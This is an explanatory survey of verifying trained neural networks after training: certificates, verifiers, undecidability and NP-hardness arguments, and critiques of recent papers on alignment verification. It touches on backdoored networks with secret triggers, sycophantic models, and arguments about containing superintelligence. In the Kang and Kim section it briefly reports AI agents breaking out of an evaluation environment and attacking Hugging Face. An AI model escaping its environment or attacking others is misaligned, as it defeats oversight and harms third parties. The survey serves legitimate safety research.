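# Verifying the Safety of Large Neural Networks After Training

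## What it means to verify a trained network after the fact

Post-hoc verification is the attempt to establish that a neural network has some stated property by analysing it after training has ended. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts these weights until the network does well on a large collection of examples. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that people commonly see networks as programs that emerge from data. An engineer checking ordinary software for misbehaviour can at least start from source code that somebody wrote for a reason, but a trained network has no such code.

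The people who have to verify a trained network often had no part in training it. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) points out that hospitals and regulators increasingly receive prediction models without the data behind them. Anyone can observe how such a model usually behaves, but the worry is what it might do on inputs that nobody has tried.

### Networks as functions

A network takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. For an image classifier the inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels and the outputs are scores, one for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Between input and output the numbers pass through a series of layers. A linear layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called a bias, and it does this once for every number it passes on, with different weights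 each time. In matrix notation this is y = Wx + b, where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. (Training sets the biases too, so they count among the weights here.)

Linear layers stacked directly on one another are equivalent to a single linear layer, so designers put a simple non-linear function between them. The most common one in work on verification is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron computes one weighted sum and passes it through such a function. The network is a composition of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input.

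A network small enough to work out on paper will serve for the rest of the section. Its images have two pixels, a left one x₁ and a right one x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It has two neurons in the middle:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The score for the label "light" is h₁ + h₂, and the score for "dark" is 1.3 for every image. For the image (0.8, 0.4), the neurons take the values 1.2 and 0.4. The score for "light" is then 1.6, which is higher than 1.3, so the network's answer is "light".

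In a real network, training would have found these numbers. Training starts from initial weights, usually random, and repeatedly shifts each one slightly in whatever direction reduces the errors on the training examples. When training stops, the weights are fixed, and so is the function they define. Post-hoc verification begins at this point and takes the function as given.

A language model is a network of this kind run in a loop. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. Its output is a score for every possible next token. A surrounding program picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is a finite calculation, but the loop can continue for as long as the program allows. Language models also contain other types of layers, most importantly attention layers,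 which combine information from different positions in the text. The weights determine what these layers compute as well.

### Why readable weights do not make a network transparent

Neural networks are opaque even to people who have the file and can read every weight. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", which is not knowing which patterns in the world the finished function has encoded, from "learning opacity", which is not knowing how training arrived at them. Even a network's designers, who have full access to the learning process, may not understand how the network learns.

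For the two-pixel network, a little algebra removes the first kind of ignorance. The score for "light" is the larger of 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂, so only the left pixel, when bright, can produce the answer "light" by itself. Nobody can do this algebra for a network with millions of neurons, and looking at neurons one at a time is of limited help. In most networks, every neuron connects to every neuron in the adjacent layers. Training spreads even simple concepts over many neurons, and a single neuron may help represent several unrelated features, which is called superposition. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* gives superposition as the reason one cannot simply match parts of a model to particular abilities.

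Recent experiments show that reading a network's weights can fail to reveal what it computes even when the network is small. Liu and Yang trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with brain haemorrhages, and planted known relationships in the data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. They then gave the weights, as text, to GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model from OpenAI, and asked what the network computed. With 353 weights and no tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs. With 3,457 weights, it recovered the two-value interaction in only one run of three, because it could not carry out the computation by reading alone. When Astra could run calculations on the network, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did as well when those calculations could only query the network's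 predictions. This result is limited as evidence about safety because the planted relationships affected ordinary patients, so ordinary queries could find them. The experiment provides no evidence that queries would find behaviour that appears only on one rare input.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found similar results with a different model and larger networks. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers that had about 125,000 weights each. The model did local arithmetic well and correctly worked out that training on some of the networks had stopped after about three steps. But it mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on pictures of animals. Most of these were single runs, and Ahmed calls them exploratory. *Weight Oracles* (2026) reports an attempt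 to train a language model specifically for this task. That model could simulate toy networks from their weights, but only when the researchers broke the calculation into explicit steps. The paper attributes the difficulty to chaining operations together rather than to access to the weights. For comparison, a language model with 0.8 billion weights, small by current standards, has about twenty thousand times as many as the largest network in Liu and Yang's study.

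### Specifications, verifiers and certificates

Formal verification tries to establish how a network behaves without requiring an understanding of how it works. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) formulates the problem as showing that, for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) satisfies a property P. The set and the property together form the specification. The paper contrasts this with testing, where each test shows whether P holds for only one input in X.

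The contents of a specification depend on the system. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They take five measurements of the position and movement of another aircraft and score five possible pieces of advice to choose one. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a specification, written by the system's engineers, under which the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here X is a range for each of the five measurements and P is a condition on the scores.

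For images there is no such list of engineering requirements, and researchers mostly study local robustness. It starts from one image x₀ and demands that the classifier keep its answer when each pixel moves by at most a fixed amount ε:

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then the highest-scoring label for x is the highest-scoring label for x₀.

Interest in robustness began with the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice could flip the answers of otherwise accurate networks. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness must also hold for images that are not in the data.

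In the two-pixel network with x₀ = (0.8, 0.4) and ε = 0.2, the left pixel may lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 and the right one from 0.2 to 0.6. At (0.6, 0.4) the score for "light" is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is less than 1.3, so the answer flips to "dark". This image is a counterexample that refutes the specification. The answer flips exactly when the left pixel is below 0.65, which is true of one permitted image in eight, so somebody who tested five permitted images at random would have a slightly better than even chance of finding no counterexample.

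The property holds for ε = 0.1. The left pixel is at least 0.7 and the right at most 0.5, so x₁ − x₂ is positive, both neurons pass on their sums unchanged, and the score for "light" is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at least 1.4. This argument is a certificate, meaning a proof or proved bound that a given network meets a given specification. It covers infinitely many images, which testing cannot do, but it applies only to this network, this original image and this ε. If retraining changes the weights, the certificate no longer applies.

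A verifier is a program that looks for such arguments automatically. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a robustness verifier as a function that returns 1 if it has proved the property, −1 if it has found a counterexample, and 0 if the attempt was inconclusive. These values mean "verified", "violated" and "unknown", and a verifier that returns "unknown" abstains. A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when the property fails, and complete if it always returns "verified" or "violated" given enough time.

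A verifier can be sound without being complete, as a crude one for the two-pixel network shows. It finds the lowest value each neuron can take on its own and adds the two. For ε = 0.05 the lowest values are 1.1 and 0.3, and the verifier returns "verified" because their sum, 1.4, exceeds 1.3. For ε = 0.1 they are 1.0 and 0.2, and the verifier has to return "unknown" because the sum is only 1.2, even though the property holds. The sum is too low because h₁ reaches its lowest value when the right pixel is at 0.3 and h₂ when it is at 0.5, which cannot both happen in one image. The verifier is therefore incomplete, but it is still sound because the true score can never fall below the sum of the separate minima. Practical verifiers extend this kind of reasoning to many layers, which is called bound propagation. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) already described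 incomplete methods as far easier to scale to large networks than complete ones.

Soundness in this sense concerns the network as a mathematical function on real numbers. Computers round their results, so a certificate for the function does not by itself cover the program that runs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at an input about three millionths larger. Rounding errors this small can add up over many layers, and Manino and colleagues note that such discrepancies are enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

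### Proof, estimate and inspection

A proof over all inputs is the strongest assurance one can have about a network because it covers inputs an adversary chooses as well as those that arise by chance. For large networks, it is often also the hardest to get.

An estimate, by contrast, gives the rate at which something happens when the inputs come from a stated source. It usually comes from sampling. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the network fails less than about three times in a thousand. One can also try to compute the rate from the weights without running the network on samples, as with the figure of one in eight above. This is called a mechanistic estimate, and producing one for networks of realistic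 size is a research problem. Either kind of estimate is only as reliable as its assumption about where the inputs come from. A network with a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody has deliberately planted and that appears only on a secret trigger, may almost never fail on ordinary text but fail every time someone uses the trigger.

Inspection means looking at what happens inside the network. A transparency tool is any method that reads a network's internal activity or weights to work out what the network is computing. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises an example from Takehi and colleagues at MIT, who asked GPT-6 Astra to spot which of two small language models was sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It failed in all four attempts when given only the weights, but picked the right model in all three pairs when given a tool that displayed the models'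 attention patterns. Unlike proofs and estimates, inspection may reveal something that nobody thought to put in a specification. But failing to find a problem does not prove that the network has none. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing methods as offering only partial explanations of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

People disagree about whether checking a large network after training can establish that it is safe. Some say it can't, and that safety has to come from how the network is built. Agarwal (2026), for example, argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that nobody can formally certify alignment over unlimited inputs. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result about what no algorithm can decide for all programs, and on how much computation it takes to check even finite networks. Others say that checking can work for the networks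 people actually train, provided the result is sometimes allowed to be inconclusive.

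## Does undecidability rule verification out?

The most sweeping objection to post-hoc verification comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do. It runs as follows:

1. A trained network is a program. Since nobody wrote it, it might be any program at all.
2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do.
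3. Safety is a non-trivial property of what a program does.
4. Therefore nobody can train a network first and prove it safe afterwards.

Those who argue this way usually add that programmers get provably correct software by writing it with a proof in mind, and hardly ever by writing it carelessly and repairing it later, so verifying a trained network looks hopeless. Some conclude that no AI built by current methods can be aligned, which means pursuing the objectives its makers intended. That conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true, because a program may be safe even if nobody can prove it.

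Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) state the argument formally in the peer-reviewed paper *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They derive from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture rather than from work on a finished model.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

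The theorem rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and every input. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

A partial computable function is a function that some program computes. It may be undefined on some inputs, because some programs run forever on some inputs. We number all programs and write φₓ for the function that program x computes. Rice's theorem states that if a set P contains at least one partial computable function but not all of them, no algorithm can take an arbitrary x and always answer correctly whether φₓ belongs to P. The theorem covers only what programs compute, not properties of their text, such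 as length, which are easy to decide.

The proof shows that an algorithm for deciding membership in P would also solve the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D decides whether the function a program computes is in P, and suppose the function that is undefined everywhere is not in P. (If it is, the same argument works with P replaced by its complement and D's answers reversed.) Let g be a program whose function is in P. For any program M and input i, we can write a program Q that, on any input y, runs M on i, discards the result, and then runs g on y. If M halts on i, Q computes the same function as g, which is in P. If M runs forever, so does Q on every input, so its function is undefined everywhere and is not in P. Running D on Q would therefore determine whether M halts on i, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case.

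### One program and all programs

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but not a proof about a particular one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whose behaviour is easy to predict. The certificate for the two-pixel network is also a proof about a particular program. Undecidability does not apply to a single yes-or-no question about one program, because either the algorithm that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct. The difficulty is knowing which, and that requires a proof about that program.

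Rice's theorem does not rule out a general verification method that may answer "unknown". A defender of the objection can argue that proofs about single programs are of little use, because developers do not know in advance what training will produce and so need a method that they can apply to any resulting network, keeping those that pass and discarding the others. The defender considers this close enough to deciding a property of arbitrary programs. But developers can also discard the networks for which the answer is "unknown", so the method does not have to decide every case. It may discard nearly every network, though the theorem does not imply that it will.

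A safe program may have no proof of its safety. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unprovable, including some that a particular program never does a particular thing. This limits what can be guaranteed for programs in general, but it is no reason to think that a particular network's safety is unprovable.

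### Networks with finitely many inputs

The objection's first premise also overstates what training can produce. Training sets the weights in a fixed arrangement of layers. In a feed-forward network, where values pass once from input to output, the number of additions and multiplications is the same whatever the weights are, so the network always halts. Rice's proof needs the program Q, which runs M for as long as M takes, and no choice of weights turns a feed-forward network into Q.

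Melo and colleagues themselves call alignment "decidable, though intractable" when the inputs are L bits long, because one can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply a "judge function" that determines whether each output is acceptable. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels each, which makes 256⁷⁸⁴ = 2⁶²⁷², or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images. A local robustness specification that lets each pixel move by up to 8 levels in either direction still covers as many as 17⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly 10⁹⁶⁵. The observable universe has something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Checking every image is therefore possible in principle but would take far too much computation, and a certificate like the one for the two-pixel network does not require it.

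Melo and colleagues also object that establishing a property of a finite computer would require a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. This regress is less serious than it looks, because the checking computer only has to run the verifier correctly and does not have to be aligned itself. Somebody wrote the verifier, so people can examine it in ways they cannot examine a trained network.

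### Where undecidability returns

Halting becomes a real question once a network runs in a loop. If a language model always picks the highest-scoring token and its input is limited to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, it must either stop or return to an earlier text and repeat itself from there, because there are finitely many texts of that length. But an agent that writes notes to files and reads them back could, in the idealised case where the files can grow without limit, carry out the instructions of any program. No algorithm can then tell, for every set of instructions, whether an agent following them will ever take some forbidden action. Capping the number of steps makes the question decidable again, and Melo and colleagues want the definition of alignment to include a guarantee of halting.

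Kang and Kim (2026), in the unreviewed preprint *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, give a definition of safety that suits programs of this kind. A program is safe if running it on any input x for any number of steps s produces no violation. The claim that a program is safe is therefore a Π₁ statement, which is true if a checkable condition holds for every number. Its negation is a Σ₁ statement, which is true if at least one number meets a checkable condition. One successful attack therefore proves a program unsafe, but no list of failed attacks proves it safe. Kang and Kim show that for any automatic attacker, even one guided by a model that has learned from every known exploit, and any computable rule for when it gives up, there are infinitely many unsafe programs on which it gives up without having found anything. They apply this result to the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke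 out of an evaluation environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Kang and Kim admit that the theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, since a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. They still treat the safety of a real system as a Π₁ statement because nobody can check 2ⁿ states when n is in the billions. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about how much computation the check would take, and Turing's theorem no longer supports it. The safety of a feed-forward network fits the definition of a Π₁ statement even less well, because the network runs for a fixed number of steps and the check only has to cover a finite list of inputs.

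A proof can still be possible when a program loops forever. The usual method, which Kang and Kim describe, is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. Suppose a purchasing agent can pay only through a simple program that rejects any payment larger than the remaining budget. Total spending starts within the budget and no step can push it over, so it stays within the budget however long the agent runs and whatever the network inside it proposes. The proof does not show whether the purchases are sensible.

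### The Collatz example

Even a tiny program can be very hard to reason about. The standard example is the Collatz conjecture. The program starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Nobody has managed to prove it despite enormous effort, but there are partial results, such as a proof that for large enough N, at least N^0.84 of the numbers up to N reach 1. Sceptics about verifying networks after training infer that if such a simple rule is so hard to analyse, a network with 175 billion trained parameters may well contain something worse. They would instead restrict how networks are built so that such problems never arise.

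The conjecture covers infinitely many starting numbers, but computers work with only finitely many. A program that stores whole numbers in 64 bits, for example, can only start from numbers below 2⁶⁴, and computers have confirmed the conjecture for all numbers up to 2⁷¹. One might therefore say the question is settled for such a program.

That reply is too quick, because a sequence can rise far above its starting number. When an intermediate value reaches 2⁶⁴, it no longer fits in 64 bits, and a typical program keeps only the last 64 binary digits. From then on it computes a different function. An 8-bit program shows the problem with smaller numbers. The true sequence from 85 goes to 3 × 85 + 1 = 256 and then halves down to 1. But 256 is 2⁸, which is one too large for 8 bits, so the program stores 0. Half of 0 is 0, so the program never reaches 1. A 64-bit program fails in the same way when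 it starts from (2⁶⁴ − 1)/3, or 6,148,914,691,236,517,205, even though the true sequence from that number reaches 1.

So the property that looked established for 64-bit numbers is false of the 64-bit program, and a single counterexample proves it. The example supports a narrower worry than undecidability, which rounding errors also raise, that a property true in exact arithmetic may fail in the program. The example also depends on a loop of unknown length, whereas a feed-forward network can apply a rule like Collatz's only as many times as its layers allow.

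### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known use of undecidability in AI safety concerns machines far more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a function Harm(R, D), which is true if running program R on input D will harm humans, where D may be as complex as the state of the world. It then describes a program that runs a Turing machine T (Turing's idealised computer, with unlimited memory) on an input I and, if T halts, carries out a procedure that harms humans. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so anyone who could always compute Harm could solve the halting problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which also takes the position that powerful AI cannot be contained, notes that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

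Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine, and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly derives undecidable behaviour for any "sufficiently expressive" AI system and presumes that general intelligence needs such a system. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also follow any program, as Turing remarked, but nobody infers from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

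The assumption is doubtful for another reason. If the machine will run any program in its input, including one that calls the harmful operation, then some inputs lead to harm, and a verifier checking for safety on all inputs can immediately reject the machine. Only the question of which inputs are harmful remains undecidable. If the programs it simulates cannot call the harmful operation, its ability to simulate them gives no evidence about whether it will do harm.

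Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the proposal to restrict the class of programs. They answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be restricted in this way. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what makes a machine useful, and no theorem supports it. They also draw a comparison with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all those with n internal states that eventually stop, writes the most symbols on a blank tape. No algorithm recognises busy beavers for every n. As they explain, this does not make the question unanswerable for a given n, but the algorithm has to become more complex without limit as n grows. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case, which was open when Alfonseca and colleagues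 wrote, with a computer-checked proof.

They also say that, at best, people would have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This holds only for a checker that must always reach a verdict, since one that may abstain can avoid wrong verdicts altogether. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem, although the text keeps the qualification that no *single* algorithm can decide whether a machine is harmful.

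### What a verifier cannot say about programs that consult it

Abstaining limits which problems a system can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove one version of this limit in an unreviewed preprint, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They call an AI system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They call it an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI.

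In the simplest case, let A be a system that judges whether programs halt and always gives some answer. Let G be a program that queries A about G itself. If A answers that G halts, G runs forever; otherwise, G stops immediately. If A is safe, it cannot answer that G halts, because giving that answer would make it false. So G stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude this with certainty from the same reasoning, but A cannot give that answer.

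The problem remains even for finite computations. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that provably does not halt within T steps if the verifier A is safe. The proof is short, but A itself must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. This result is more interesting than those that depend on infinite running time because it shows that a sound verifier can fail to answer questions that exhaustive search could settle.

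But safety in this theorem is a property of A's answers, not of a network that someone else is checking. If A is the verifier, the theorem implies that someone can write a program that calls A and thereby defeats it. A feed-forward network cannot do this, because a verifier that works through the network's layers does at least as much arithmetic as one pass of the network, and the network would have to fit all of that into a single pass along with everything else it computes. An agent that can run programs as tools might be able to consult its own verifier, and Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that such calls may not be implausible in general-purpose systems.

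### Complexity and self-modification

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also an unreviewed preprint, claims a different kind of limit. Hasan treats safety as a property of one interaction. A string x encodes an input, the AI system's output and a policy, and P(x) is true if the output satisfies the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that, for any sound formal system, once n is large enough, the formal system cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. Otherwise, a program much shorter than n could search through all proofs, find the first proof of such a statement and print its x, which would contradict K(x) > n.

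The proof is correct, but it does not depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a formal system cannot prove "K(x) > n" for large n, so it cannot prove any conjunction that includes that statement either. Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all policy-compliant interactions of high complexity does not follow, because one can prove P(x) without proving anything about K(x). If the policy is that a car must not exceed 50 km/h, a verifier only has to compare one number with 50, however complicated the street scene in the input is. The result therefore does not limit the verification of networks.

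Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, another unreviewed preprint, argues against the appeal to finiteness. As in Rice's theorem, a system is safe if the function it computes belongs to a set P of functions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search decides safety for any fixed finite structure, but argues that an AGI that rewrites itself would need a guarantee for every finite configuration it might become. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 implies that no algorithm can even list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. But someone who verifies a finished network is asking about one finite structure, and verifying it again after retraining means asking the same kind of question about another.

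The preprint also contains a theorem about self-modification, in which a rule Φ turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that, even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. The preprint's own example refutes this inference. In the example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and Φ always produces a successor that runs forever on every input except 0. No successor is ever safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every program known to be safe. The theorem's question is undecidable in this example because answering it requires deciding whether the present program is safe.

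## How hard checking a finite network is

A simple procedure can always correctly determine whether a feed-forward ReLU network meets a specification made of linear inequalities. Each neuron is either active, passing on its sum, or inactive, returning zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce this pattern are those that satisfy certain linear inequalities. Checking whether the function can take a forbidden value on those inputs is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. The procedure solves a linear program for every pattern of active and inactive neurons.

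The two-pixel network has two neurons and so four patterns, but a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. The question is decidable, but no computer will ever finish checking that many patterns one by one.

Whether a much faster procedure could exist is a question in complexity theory. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and computer scientists treat this as a rough boundary of what is practical. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Such an algorithm would mean that P = NP, which most researchers believe is false, though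 nobody has proved that it is.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate its specification is NP-complete. Deciding whether the network always meets its specification is therefore coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. A counterexample is a short proof that a network violates its specification. But unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt, some networks that meet their specifications have no short proof of any kind that they do.

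### From 3-SAT to a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each joining three literals (variables or their negations). The problem is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

To turn a formula into a network, we give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The literal "a" has the value a, and "not c" has the value 1 − c. Each clause becomes

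y = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of its three literals).

For "a or b or not c", the sum is a + b + (1 − c). If at least one literal is true, the sum is 1 or more, the ReLU returns 0, and y = 1. If all three are false, the sum is 0, the ReLU returns 1, and y = 0. The ReLU keeps a clause with two or three true literals from counting more than once. The network adds the outputs of its n clauses, and the total is n exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

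This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and a network accepts anything in between. If every variable is ½, every clause has a sum of 1.5 and an output of 1, so the total is n even for a formula that nobody can satisfy. The network therefore also computes, for each variable x and some small positive ε,

b(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε).

At x = 0, b(x) is ε. It falls to 0 as x rises to ε, stays there until x reaches 1 − ε, and climbs back to ε at x = 1, so requiring b(x) = ε forces x to be 0 or 1. The specification is that no input with values between 0 and 1 gives both a total of n and b(x) = ε for every variable. The counterexamples are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula, so the specification holds if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. For k variables the network needs only n + 2k ReLUs, so a fast verifier that was always correct would also solve 3-SAT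 quickly.

The proof by Katz and colleagues has a slip at this point. It requires b(x) to lie between 0 and ε, which is true of every x from 0 to 1 and so excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this part of the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also filled a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP, because Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample can always be written with reasonably few digits. They saw no reason to doubt the result itself, and they strengthened it. The problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if all weights and biases come from a set of three values: one negative, zero and one positive. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows. The difficulty comes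 from the number of on-or-off choices and doesn't depend on depth or finely tuned weights.

### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Agarwal bases the argument against certifying alignment on a trilemma. No verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (able to run in time polynomial in the size of the system), though any two of the three are possible. Exhaustive search over neuron patterns is sound and complete but not tractable. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but not sound. Agarwal puts benchmark scores and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, in the same category as that program.

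A verifier that may answer "unknown" is incomplete. It can still be sound and tractable, because the trilemma does not imply that it must fail on any particular network.

For feed-forward networks, the trilemma follows from NP-completeness alone, assuming P ≠ NP. Agarwal adds a second theorem, which is supposed to hold even if P = NP: a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, because it can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that take an input x between 0 and 1 and have a single weight θ. They output 1 when x exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ ≤ 0.05. A verifier with no test inputs between 0.04 and 0.06 cannot distinguish a system with θ = 0.04, which is aligned, from one with θ = 0.06, which is not.

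But a verifier that reads the weight only has to compare θ with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and tractable for this family. The second theorem is correct about testing, because its proof assumes a verifier that can only query outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system. If the verifier has a feed-forward network's weights, P = NP would in fact remove the barrier, since coNP-complete problems would then also have polynomial-time algorithms.

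Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 neurons, to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A sound and fast verifier that uses bound propagation certified boxes covering up to 49% of this region. It was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more, and for the whole region it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. This gap comes from the verifier's crude bounds, although Agarwal presents it as the gap that the second theorem guarantees. A slower method would close it. Each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, so solving at most 529 linear programs would settle whether the output is at least 0.5 throughout the region.

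Gumbau Mezquita claims that the same trilemma holds for the class of all ordered finite models. This claim, too, is about a single method that has to handle every system in a very large class.

### Larger claims from hardness

Yao (2025) goes much further in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that machine learning logically cannot produce AI that is both safe and highly capable. One of the paper's five "pillars" is that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, even if some error is tolerable. Yao argues that as systems become more capable, society tolerates less risk and the work needed to verify them grows exponentially, until the required assurance cannot be achieved.

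The exponential worst case is taken over every function an architecture could compute. Yao measures expressiveness by the number m of inputs on which an architecture can produce any pattern of yes and no answers. This number is the same whichever function training produces, and an architecture that can represent very complicated functions can also represent simple ones. A large m therefore does not mean that a given trained network is hard to verify.

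The claim about tolerable error also has a problem. Yao calls a system ε-robustly safe if no input leads to catastrophe and no input within distance ε of another does either. The first condition already covers every input, so ε-robust safety is the same as perfect safety. The paper also measures error as the share of inputs on which the system behaves unsafely. This measure allows some tolerance, but sampling can bound it without solving a coNP-complete problem. For Yao's requirement of one in a billion, about three billion trials with no unsafe behavior would be enough for 95% confidence. That is a lot of trials, but the number doesn't grow exponentially with the system's capability.

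Yao's central argument is that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules, but only somebody who had all the rules could supply the examples needed to teach a system to be safe. The same argument would apply to recognising cats, yet image classifiers get most new pictures right without anyone having listed the rules. They still make mistakes, so the argument may be a reason to doubt that training yields perfection.

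*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies questions that a certifier might ask about a ReLU network by difficulty. Some are no harder than ordinary verification. For example, deciding whether a score can ever fall when a particular input rises is coNP-complete. Detecting whether a network has a backdoor trigger that works on every input is harder, because even confirming a guessed trigger is coNP-complete. When the trigger is made of symbols from a fixed list, Wurm shows that the detection problem is complete for the level of difficulty above NP and coNP. A polynomial number of robustness checks therefore cannot settle it, unless a widely believed conjecture about these levels is false.

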